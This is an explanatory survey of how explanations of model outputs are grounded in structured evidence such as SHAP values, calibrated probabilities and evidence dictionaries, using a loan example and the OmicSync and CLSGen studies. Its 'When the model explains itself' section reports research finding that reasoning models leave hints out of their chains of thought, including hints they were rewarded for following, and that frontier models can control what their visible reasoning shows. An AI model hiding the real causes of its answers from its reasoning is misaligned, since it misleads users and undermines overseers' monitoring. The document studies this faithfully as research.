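# Grounding language-model explanations in structured evidence

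## What an explanation of a model's output can be grounded in

Explainable AI research tries to account for individual outputs of machine-learning models whose workings nobody can read directly. Its established methods return numbers, such as a weight for each input. More recently, people have begun using large language models to turn those numbers into prose, and they also routinely ask language models to explain their own answers. Language models can write fluent explanations without any evidence for them, so researchers have looked for ways to ground the text. They commonly give the language model a fixed record of what the predicting model computed and restrict the explanation to that record. The model whose output needs explaining is the *explained model*, the language model that writes the text is the *explainer*, and the record is the *structured evidence*.

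Some of the demand for such explanations comes from law. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring, education and employment among its high-risk uses. Article 86 of the Act gives people subject to a decision involving a high-risk system the right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's part in it (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*).

### A refused loan

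Take an invented case. A lender trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. The classifier has three inputs: the length of the loan, the balance of the applicant's account, and the number of missed payments on file. One applicant asks for 48 months, has €150 in the account and has never missed a payment. The score comes out at 0.70 and the lender refuses. A language model receives the score and the application form, and writes:

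> We could not approve your loan because you started your current job only seven months ago, which makes your income over a four-year term hard to rely on.

The form did ask about employment. The classifier has no employment input, so the job cannot have moved the score.

What did move it is a question for *feature attribution*, which gives each input a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. The commonest scores are SHAP values. A SHAP value averages a feature's contribution over all possible combinations of features, and the values are additive: together with a baseline (typically the classifier's average score) they sum to the score itself. With made-up numbers for this applicant:

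0.30 (baseline) + 0.28 (48-month term) + 0.17 (€150 balance) − 0.05 (no missed payments) = 0.70

Put those numbers together with the threshold and the three input values, and the lender has a small piece of structured evidence.

Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models write explanations for people whom a classifier had scored unfavorably in lending, employment and education. Each prompt contained a description of the data, the person's profile, the predicted probability and threshold, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. One letter to a credit applicant described 48 months as far longer than the average of about 18 among approved applicants. In some conditions the profile also included the person's sex or age, with a statement that the classifier had not used them, so a prompt can contain both information that contributed to the score and information that did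 not.

### Four properties that come apart

The sentence about the job meets some of the standards for a good explanation and fails others. An explanation is *correct about the world* if the facts it cites about the applicant and about lending are true. It is *grounded* if the supplied evidence supports each of its claims, and *faithful* if it correctly reports what drove the explained model's output. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing. Small changes to the loan case show that these four properties are distinct.

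| Sentence in the letter | Circumstances | Correct | Grounded | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your seven months in the job counted against you." | The applicant did start seven months ago, and new employees do default more often. The classifier has no such input. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "The 48-month term counted most against you." | The SHAP values come from last year's classifier. The current one relies mainly on the balance. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
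| "The long term hurt you more because your balance was low." | This is how the classifier works, but the evidence gives one number per input and nothing about combinations. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Your balance of €150 counted against you." | A clerk typed 150 for 15,000. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, except to the applicant |
| "Your clean payment record counted slightly against you." | The classifier learned this from people who had never borrowed, and in this variant the SHAP value is positive. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

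*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of the last two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case where faithfulness has legal consequences. In the loan example, an applicant who believes the letter will wait a year, reapply for 48 months with the same €150, and score 0.70 again. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since a text can persuade people whether or not the model was right.

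Correctness about the world needs its own column because people easily mistake a good argument for a true report of how the model reached its output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that the right argument for solving a task is independent of how a particular model solved it. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds the criterion of utility, meaning whether an explanation helps readers do what they set out to do. A faithful explanation can still be unhelpful, for example if it consists of forty lines of decimals.

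The word "faithful" can be misleading in this literature. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a text faithful when it agrees with the SHAP values in the prompt. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) compares the ranks, signs and values in a text with the SHAP table and, if it finds no mismatch, labels the text "100% faithful to the SHAP table". Both checks establish groundedness, so the letter built on last year's classifier, in the second row above, would pass them.

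### From computation to text

Two intermediate products lie between the classifier's arithmetic and the letter. The first is a *model signal*, a quantity such as a probability or a feature weight that someone reads off the explained model. The second is the structured evidence, which someone builds by selecting and arranging signals and input facts. The explainer then turns this evidence into text. Each of these three steps can go wrong in a different way.

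Feature attributions are measurements, and different methods can produce different results. Pratama and Tseng (2026) describe a set of attributions as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, they built a loan-default system on 32,581 applications and explained it with both SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one case. The two methods largely agreed on which ten features mattered (an overlap of 0.80) but not on their order, where the rank correlation was 0.43 and not statistically significant. One order may be wrong, or the methods may measure different things that are both called importance. Either way, the measurements don't justify a letter that opens with "the main reason".

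A probability is a signal too, and it can mislead in another way. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of 100 applicants who score 0.70, about 70 go on to default. Pratama and Tseng's system missed the calibration standard that they had set for it. A letter that quoted its score as a likelihood of default could copy the number exactly and still give the applicant a false idea of the risk. (Even a well-calibrated 0.70 contains no information about why the score is 0.70.)

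Arranging the evidence means leaving some of it out. Pratama and Tseng's classifier had 17 input columns, and the explainer received the top four drivers for the applicant. It also received the five features that mattered most across all applicants. This seems risky because a reason that holds for borrowers in general may not apply to this one. In the invented case, a record cut to its top two features would lose the −0.05 for the clean payment history. The record would still be accurate, but the letter could no longer tell the applicant what had counted in their favour.

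An explainer can still misreport the evidence it is given. In the case that Pratama and Tseng audited, the text presented three of its four drivers as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. This happened even though the prompt restricted the explainer to named features and forbade numerals. It was a single case, and the explainer was phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that is tiny by current standards, so it is poor evidence of how often a frontier model would make the same error. Larger models also make false statements, though. Van den Bulck and colleagues found plausible but false statements in texts from their five models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. Particular feature values triggered the errors, so the errors were more common in social groups where those values were more common. A more accurate explainer removed that disparity.

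A text can also get every sign right and still add a claim that the evidence doesn't support. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares two explanations of one credit decision. The plain description lists five features with their SHAP values. The narrative describes the model as starting with the credit amount, then meeting a counterweight in the applicant's age, then building on that shift. The narrative reads far better, but SHAP values have no order in time, so they don't support its account of the classifier considering one feature and then another.

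### Evidence from changed inputs

Attributions describe the actual input, but applicants often want to know about a different one. A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output: "Had you asked for 24 months, we would have approved the loan." It is *valid* if the classifier, run again with 24 months, does score the applicant at 0.50 or below, and *minimal* if no smaller change, such as 36 months, would also have changed the output.

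Only running the classifier again can establish a counterfactual, such as whether a 24-month term would bring this applicant's score under the threshold. Subtracting the SHAP value for the 48-month term, 0.28, leaves 0.42, which is well under the threshold. But the 0.28 compares 48 months with a background of other applicants, averaged over many combinations of features, not with 24 months for this applicant.

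A *contrastive explanation* explains why a model produced one output rather than another. The actual output is the *fact* and the alternative is the *foil*. The foil is obvious when there are only two possible outcomes, but suppose the lender can also refer an application to a loan officer. The 48-month term might explain why this applicant was refused rather than approved, while the low balance explains why they were refused rather than referred. Both explanations can be faithful, so if a letter doesn't state the foil, the applicant may get an answer to a different question from the one they asked.

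### When the model explains itself

In the loan case, the explainer is separate from the classifier and has no direct access to its internal workings, so anything it gets right about the classifier must come from the evidence, general knowledge or luck. But the lender can collect plenty of evidence before the explainer starts writing, by reading the score, computing attributions, and rerunning the classifier on as many altered applications as it likes.

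A *self-explanation* differs in that the same language model gives both the answer and the reasons. Nothing in ordinary training forces the stated reasons to match the computation that produced the answer. Outside evidence is also harder to get. Token probabilities are available if the provider exposes them, and internal activations if the weights are open. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. This text is hard to interpret as evidence because it may be part of the computation, a report on it, or neither. Anyone can change the prompt and see whether the answer changes, which requires no special access.

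In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention the hints that influence their answers. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint at one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

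This design is useful because the experimenters know one cause of the answer, having introduced it themselves. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation, that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. When the model can solve a problem only by writing out its reasoning, the chain of thought may have to include the real reason for the answer.

The percentages vary widely between models, so no single figure can represent reasoning models in general. In a similar test, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found acknowledgement rates of 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried the same six categories of hint as Anthropic on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young's more useful finding may be that, by a keyword count, about 87.5% of the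 reasoning traces acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, and the final answer is the part most people read.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models' explanations on questions without planted hints. It asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", using pairs where exactly one answer should be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the response printed in the paper, it reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern. With the names swapped, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, and in the printed response it argued that "south of" means little between continents.

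Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the failures matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. Across 4,834 pairs, the unfaithful share ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, so a pair could meet these criteria without any rationalising. This objection is weaker for the 18% of unfaithful pairs, in the median model, that kept the same facts and switched only the argument, but it retains some force for the rest. Arcuschin and colleagues also describe the "behavioural" faithfulness they measure as necessary but not sufficient, because a model could answer both versions correctly through reasoning that its text leaves out.

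All these models are old by now, and as models have become more capable, their written reasoning has become less informative. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had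 earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. AISI still holds that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. But a model that can do such tasks without writing anything down can also leave the step that determined its answer out of the reasoning it does write.

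## Giving a language model another model's confidence, uncertainty and evidence

Besides SHAP values, the record in the loan example can include the classifier's confidence, a measure of how stable its output is, and the outcomes of similar applicants. Several of these numbers measure something narrower than their names suggest.

### What each signal measures

The simplest signal is the *class probability*, the classifier's score for the output it chose. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model edits a text until a classifier changes its label. The language model can receive the class probability as feedback, alone or with SHAP values.

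When there are more than two possible outputs, adding the *margin*, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, helps. Suppose the lender can approve, refuse or refer an application. Scores of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 have the same maximum as 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but the top two scores are almost tied in the first set (a margin of 0.02) and clearly separated in the second (0.22).

A neural network can also supply an uncertainty score through *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, normally only during training. If engineers leave it on afterwards and run the same application through the network ten times, they get ten slightly different outputs. The variance of those outputs serves as a measure of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge rather than from chance in the world. When the variance is low, the outputs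 are similar but may well all be wrong, since the thinned-out networks all learned from the same data.

Feature weights don't show how sure the model was of its output. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) makes this point about LIME, which uses the model's point predictions and ignores their uncertainty. LIME's feature ranking also changes with random noise and the number of samples it draws. Errors in the model's probabilities can affect the weights too. LIME and SHAP both query the model on inputs with some features removed, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) found that both gave more accurate importance scores once the model was calibrated.

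Neighbouring cases are a different sort of evidence. If four of the five most similar past applicants defaulted, that supports the refusal. It describes how the classifier reached the refusal only if the classifier actually looks at neighbours, which most don't. (In fact-checking, a record can also list passages that contradict each other.)

### Turning a score into a reliable probability

An explainer usually has to put a number into words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a ten-step scale on which "almost certain" covers 0.9 to 1.0 and "highly likely" covers 0.8 to 0.9. Suppose a classifier with two possible outputs gives its chosen output a score of 0.95 on each of 200 held-out cases and is right on 160 of them. An explainer that writes "the model is almost certain" reports the score correctly, but few readers would guess from those words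 that the classifier is wrong one time in five at that score.

The usual measure of this problem is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The ECE for the 200 cases is 0.15. Suppose the classifier also gave 0.60 on another 300 cases and was right on 180, so it was perfectly calibrated on those. The ECE over all 500 is then 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.06. That looks low, but the confidence behind each "almost certain" is still 15 points too high.

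A score can have a low ECE and still be useless. The classifier is right on 340 of the 500 cases, so attaching 0.68 to every prediction would bring the ECE to zero without showing which predictions to trust. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data, and a baseline that always outputs the average class frequencies scored best on a measure closely related to the ECE. The paper therefore also reports measures such as log-loss, which penalises a classifier for giving a low probability to the actual outcome.

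*Temperature scaling* is the simplest way to correct miscalibrated probabilities. A neural network produces raw scores called logits and converts them to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant *T* before the conversion (*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, 2023), and a *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the outcomes in held-out data most likely. Accuracy stays the same because dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change their order (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method for neural networks and found that, surprisingly, it was often the most effective of the methods tested. *Beveridge* (2026), which builds a small decision model with calibrated probabilities, still treats it as standard.

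For two outputs, the difference between the logits equals the log-odds, so the arithmetic for the 200 cases is short:

- log-odds at 0.95: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944
- log-odds at 0.80: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386
- *T* = 2.944 / 1.386 ≈ 2.12

Dividing by 2.12 turns 0.95 into 0.80, and "almost certain" becomes something like "likely, though wrong about one time in five". With the other 300 cases included, the best single *T* is about 2.03. It lowers 0.95 to 0.81, but it also lowers the 0.60, which was already well calibrated, to 0.55. One constant can't correct one part of the range without changing the rest. It also can't separate the 160 right answers from the 40 wrong ones, because they still share a score.

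### Probability intervals

A calibrated probability can still rest on very few cases. Vovk and Petej (2012) address this in *Venn-Abers Predictors* by producing two probabilities for each new case. Their method uses *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. The height of each step is the average outcome of the cases on it. The method fits this function twice, adding the new case to the data once as if its true label were 0 and once as if it were 1. The heights at the new case in the two fits are the probabilities *p*₀ and *p*₁.

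Suppose the classifier scores a new case at 0.95 for label 1, and the 200 earlier cases at that score, 160 of them with label 1, form a step of their own. Then *p*₀ is 160/201 and *p*₁ is 161/201, or 0.796 and 0.801. With only five earlier cases, four of them with label 1, the pair would be 4/6 and 5/6, or 0.67 and 0.83. The observed frequency is 80% both times, but the wider interval in the second example shows how little evidence supports it.

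Vovk and Petej prove that at least one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, provided all the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. In their proof, the calibrated probability is the one that matches the true label, which nobody knows when the prediction is made, so the guarantee is most useful when the two numbers are close. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) treats a wide gap as a sign of low confidence in the estimate, and gives a formula for merging the pair into one number, *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₁). For the five-case example, the result is 0.71. Vovk and Petej merge the pair only to compare methods, and argue that the size of the gap is worth keeping. An explainer that received only 0.71 could not tell the reader how little evidence supported it.

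The original method retrains the classifier for each assumed label. The version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) keeps a trained model fixed and fits the two staircases on separate calibration data, which takes much less computation. The Calibrated Explanations library takes a similar approach and also attaches intervals to feature weights. Its documentation page, *Classification (Binary & Multiclass)*, states the main assumption, that the calibration data resemble the data in use, and offers no guarantee under drift. A lender that calibrated its classifier on borrowers from good years would still report probabilities based on those years during a recession, and nothing in the record would reveal the problem.

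Calibration can also make a good model worse. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark, Venn-Abers reduced log-loss by 14% on average, the largest reduction among the five methods they tested, but it improved log-loss in only 63% of instances. Strong classifiers such as CatBoost rarely benefited. Calibration may do harm partly because the cases it uses have to be taken from the training data.

### OmicSync's evidence dictionary

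In August 2026, the biology project *OmicSync* (Sadia, Ye and Cheng, 2026) put several of these signals into a single record. Biologists can photograph a slice of tissue and measure RNA and proteins at thousands of separate spots on it. They then sort the spots into regions, such as blood vessel or tumour margin. Most methods return only the regions. *OmicSync* uses a clustering model that also outputs reliability signals, and a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, explains individual assignments from those signals.

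The clustering model first turns each type of data into a vector. A component called a gate then gives weights to RNA, protein and image, and the model blends the three vectors accordingly. The gate runs ten times with dropout on. The average weights are the *routing weights*, and the sum of their variances is the *routing uncertainty*. Finally, the model measures the distance *d* from the blended vector to the centre of each region, and gives region *k* a share of

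[1 / (1 + *d*ₖ²)] / Σⱼ [1 / (1 + *d*ⱼ²)]

The shares add up to 1. The spot goes to the region with the largest share, which Sadia and colleagues call the confidence.

A routine collects six items into what they call an evidence dictionary. One spot from a brain tumour, number 3993, illustrates them.

| Item | Spot 3993 |
|---|---|
| Assigned region and its confidence | Vascular, 42.1% |
| Runner-up region and the margin | Infiltrating margin at 13.3%, so a margin of 28.8 points |
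| Routing weights and the dominant data type | RNA, with 98% of the weight |
| Routing uncertainty | 0.003 |
| Top features of the dominant data type | The genes C1QA and CAMK2N1 |
| Regions of the five nearest spots | All five Vascular |

Llama receives this dictionary and nothing else about the spot. Its instructions forbid gene names, protein names, spot numbers, citations and biological facts from anywhere else. Sadia and colleagues then put the same dictionary into five prompts:

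- *Standard* asks why the spot belongs to its region.
- *Stepwise* asks for five steps: the molecular or image evidence, the weighting of data types, the neighbours, the confidence and uncertainty, and a conclusion.
- *Counterfactual* asks whether the assignment would still have support without the top features, without the dominant data type, or with neighbours that leaned towards the runner-up.
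- *Contrastive* asks why the model chose this region over the runner-up.
- *Uncertainty* asks whether later analysis should trust the assignment.

Sadia and colleagues ran all five prompts on 40 spots, ten from each of four tissue samples, which gave 200 texts. They graded the texts with three automatic scores. The *grounding rate* is the fraction of the supplied marker genes or proteins that the text mentions. It excludes spots whose main evidence comes from the image, since image features have no names. *Confidence alignment* checks whether the text hedges when routing uncertainty is high and sounds confident when it is low. *Spatial consistency* checks whether the text correctly describes the dominant make-up of the neighbourhood.

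| Prompt | Grounding rate | Confidence alignment | Spatial consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Contrastive | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| Standard | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| Counterfactual | 0.941 | 0.600 | 0.675 |
| Uncertainty | 0.074 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The stepwise prompt scores highest by a wide margin, but it also tells the model to provide what the scores count. The uncertainty prompt has no instruction about markers, and its grounding rate is 0.074. The table largely measures how closely each prompt resembles the marking scheme.

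### What the three scores miss

The grounding rate measures only the share of supplied markers that appear in the text, so a text can score 1.00 and still contain inventions. A text on spot 3993 that named C1QA and CAMK2N1, then added three genes from Llama's general knowledge, would score 1.00. So would a text that misreported a marker's direction. Catching either error requires checking the claims in the text against the supplied evidence. For example, a rule that rejects any text with an unlisted gene would catch the added genes.

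In one published example, the model assigned a tonsil spot to macrophages, using a sample measured with an extended set of antibodies. Llama wrote that the richer protein signal gave a certainty that "the standard tonsil panel cannot achieve", but none of the six items of evidence describes another panel. Sadia and colleagues support the remark with averages from their two tonsil samples, so it may be true, but by their own rules it is an unsupported claim. In another example, the text on a blood-vessel spot states that the model "correctly prioritises" tissue structure over the surrounding cells, although the evidence contains nothing about whether the model was correct.

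Instructions to use only the supplied evidence may be least effective when that evidence is surprising. Van den Bulck and colleagues traced some errors in their credit letters to the explainer's priors overriding the SHAP values. They traced others to the explainer inventing reasons when nothing in the prompt seemed to support the refusal.

Sadia and colleagues don't test whether the confidence value in the dictionary is calibrated, and its formula gives little reason to expect that it is. The model scales each spot's vector to length 1. If the region centres also lie within distance 1 of the origin, which isn't guaranteed, no squared distance can exceed 4, so even the farthest region has a weight of at least 1/5, compared with a maximum of 1. With ten regions, the largest possible confidence is then 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 0.36. With six regions it is 0.50. That may be why the study's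 "high confidence" tier starts at 0.35. A biologist who reads "42% confidence" will probably think the model is more likely wrong than right, although 42% may be close to the highest value the formula can produce.

One of the model's training objectives also pulls each spot's shares towards a more extreme version of themselves, without reference to any correct answer. Confidence can therefore rise simply because training went on longer.

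Sadia and colleagues report a reliability audit. The nine spots with confidence of at least 0.35 had an average routing uncertainty of 0.034, against 0.111 for the eight spots below 0.20, and their neighbourhoods were more uniform (75.6% against 60.0%). This shows that the model's signals tend to be consistent with one another. To test calibration, they would have to compare confidence with how often the assignments are right. Their reference labels would have allowed a rough version of this test, although those labels come from the molecular data rather than from pathologists.

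Routing uncertainty is also easy to misread, because it measures the gate's uncertainty about whether to use RNA, protein or image data, not which region those data indicate. It can be low even when the region is unclear, and its correlation with confidence is only −0.42. Yet confidence alignment rewards assured language whenever routing uncertainty is low, even for a spot whose top two regions are nearly tied.

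The routing weights have the opposite fault, because the model doesn't use them as the record presents them. It drops any data type whose weight is below 0.3. If the weights were 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22, the record would list 28% for the second data type, although the model blended in none of its vector. An earlier stage of the network has also already mixed information between the three vectors. Sadia and colleagues call the weights proxies and decline to treat them as causal, but the dictionary given to Llama doesn't include this warning. An explanation that reports the weights accurately would therefore be grounded in the record but could still be unfaithful to how the model made its prediction.

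The counterfactual texts have the weakest support. For spot 3993, Llama predicted that the assignment would shift towards the infiltrating margin without the RNA data or without the two genes. This is a guess, and the dictionary already named the infiltrating margin as the runner-up. Nobody removed the RNA data and ran the clustering model again, although the model is built to tolerate missing data and the test would take very little effort.

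### Rewarding a model for being easy to explain

Sadia and colleagues also built a variant, OmicSync-R, in which the explanation scores feed back into the clustering model. Every 25 rounds of training, it picks ten spots. For each one it draws a region at random according to the shares, builds an evidence dictionary for that region, and asks Llama to justify the assignment. The reward is

0.5 × grounding rate + 0.3 × confidence alignment + 0.2 × spatial consistency

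If the reward is above a running average, training makes that region slightly more likely for that spot, and if it is below, slightly less likely. This method, called REINFORCE, needs no access to Llama's internals. The run used 220 queries to Llama. The reward had a weight of 0.02, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary clustering objective.

Sadia and colleagues tried it on the breast cancer sample only. Agreement with the reference labels, measured by the adjusted Rand index, rose from 45.73 to 46.72. The index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of spots belongs together, corrected for chance, and has a maximum here of 100. The gain of 0.99 is less than half the base model's reported spread of 2.21, so ordinary variation between runs could easily have produced it. Eight of nine clustering measures improved, but they all describe the same grouping and many of them overlap,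 so they are weaker evidence than eight independent improvements would be.

The result also depends on having ten clusters. With six to nine clusters, OmicSync-R's agreement was between 23.68 and 27.77. Going from ten clusters to nine cut agreement nearly in half, which shouldn't happen if easily explained assignments were generally better.

The assignments also didn't become much easier to explain. The average reward was 0.551 at the first update, peaked at 0.706, and ended at 0.553. The grounding rate, which makes up half of the reward, started at 0.98 and could barely improve. The published component scores and stated weights don't reproduce the average rewards; for the first update, they give 0.69. Image spots, which have no grounding rate, may explain the difference.

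The general idea has some merit, because if two models are equally accurate, people can more easily check the one with simpler reasons. But OmicSync-R's reward doesn't test whether the chosen region is right. When the random draw picks a wrong region, Llama receives a dictionary built around that region and argues for it, and the argument earns the full grounding score if it repeats the markers. The spatial score may also favour regions that match the neighbours, because an explainer has more reason to mention neighbours that support its conclusion. Optimising harder for this score could erase small structures such as a lone blood vessel. One of the study's examples is a vessel spot with no vessel spots among its five neighbours.

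The lender could run into the same trouble if it rewarded its classifier for refusals that produced high-scoring letters. A refusal with one large cause is easier to explain than one that depends on how the loan term, the balance and the payment history combine, so the classifier would drift towards single causes, even where combinations predict default better. If people graded the letters for plausibility, the classifier might drift towards whatever they already believed about borrowers. Once the lender has trained on the letter score, a high score is no longer independent evidence that the letters are good.

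### When one language model supplies both the probability and the explanation

In OmicSync, one model produces the numbers and another writes the text. Some applications ask a single language model for both, and the obvious way to do this is to have it state a probability in its answer. Stated probabilities are usually too high. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that when language models make predictions with confidence above 0.9, substantially fewer than 90% of them may be correct. *Beveridge* notes that a base model's next-word probabilities can still be well calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models also encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy internally, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs the confidence they state.

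Asking a model to be more cautious only somewhat improves how well its hedging matches its uncertainty. In *MetaFaith* (2025), models without special instructions matched the two about as poorly as random hedging would, or worse. Prompts that asked for hedging raised the score for this match by up to 0.2, but models still hedged in the wrong places even with the best prompt for each dataset.

Training improves calibration much more. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to state better confidence and cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.459 to 0.085 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts. The share of wrong answers to which the model gave a confidence above 0.5 fell from 92.2% to 4.0%, while its accuracy barely changed. *ConfTuner* (2025) also trains the model's stated confidence. It penalises the probability that the model gives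 to each possible confidence statement, in proportion to the squared distance between that statement and the outcome. If the model is right two times in three, the statement with the lowest expected penalty is "67%".

*CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to produce text and a probability through two separate outputs. The text comes from the model's normal output. The probability comes from a small classification head, which reads the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt. Training the two together is meant to address a problem with ordinary fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained only as a classifier, it had almost entirely lost the ability to write after 11 passes through the data, and after 13 it was producing strings of nonsense syllables.

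The training explanations come from another language model, which reads each case and produces a label with reasons. Yoon and colleagues allow it up to five tries, keep the first explanation that comes with the correct label, and drop the case if all five fail. CLSGen therefore learns to write good arguments for correct labels. Nothing in this procedure ties those arguments to what determines the classification head's output, a probability computed before the explanation is generated.

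CLSGen scored an AUROC of 0.8586 for predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital, against 0.8582 for a small conventional network. Its lead was clearer for death within 90 days, at 0.8574 against 0.8360. AUROC is the chance that a random patient who died received a higher score than a random patient who survived. It measures only ranking, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. Yoon and colleagues aim for reliable probabilities but report no calibration measure, so it is unclear whether three in ten patients with a CLSGen score of 0.30 die.

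The CLSGen evaluation checks whether the explanations fit the predicted probabilities. A second language model, reading only the explanation, inferred the same label that CLSGen had written in all but 0.03% of the 30-day cases, so the explanations support the written labels. Agreement between the written label and the classification head was lower, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because a cut-off of 0.5 works poorly for rare outcomes. CLSGen can therefore give a patient a low probability of death and also explain why the patient will die. An obvious next step would be to give the model the head's probability as evidence when it writes the explanation.

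Better classification after this kind of joint training also wouldn't show that the model uses the reasons. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned models on explanations made of random words from other explanations. These models still beat models trained without explanations, though real explanations worked best.

dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, turn the order around and use evidence to improve the probability. They asked four language models whether tweets described real disasters. In one set-up, the model pulled out the snippets that supported its answer while it was answering. In the other, it answered first and used the snippets in a second step to set its confidence. Both improved the confidence estimates. When dela Cruz and colleagues swapped the snippets for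 irrelevant ones, confidence fell significantly, so the models were responding to what the snippets said and not merely to having some. Whether the snippets had driven the original answer is a separate matter, which this design leaves open.

### A missing experiment

A natural test would give one explainer the same set of cases with three versions of the record. The first would contain the raw score, say 0.95, and the second would contain the calibrated score, say 0.80. The third would contain a score taken from another case. If the explanations were hedged just as much with shuffled scores as with real ones, the explainer would not be using the scores. If calibrated scores helped readers spot wrong predictions and raw ones didn't, calibration would be worth the effort. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

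In *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a smaller classifier's label and confidence, let it overrule the classifier, and asked for a reason when it did. In one case the classifier judged two sentences equivalent with confidence 0.82, and GPT-3.5 overruled it, saying they were about different people. On that task, judging whether sentences mean the same thing, the combination was right 86.03% of the time. Without the confidence scores, accuracy fell to 83.09%, the same as the classifier alone. On two other tasks the scores added about half a point or less. *Improving In-Context Learning with Small Language Model Ensembles* (2024) extended the method to several classifiers and again found that the value of the scores varied by task. Both studies measured the accuracy of the final label but did not grade the explanations. Removing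 a score is also a weaker test of its effect than replacing it with a wrong one.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) shuffles its signals, and performance drops by a similar amount whichever signal it shuffles. But the system uses these signals to decide when a language model should decline to answer, and it has no explainer.

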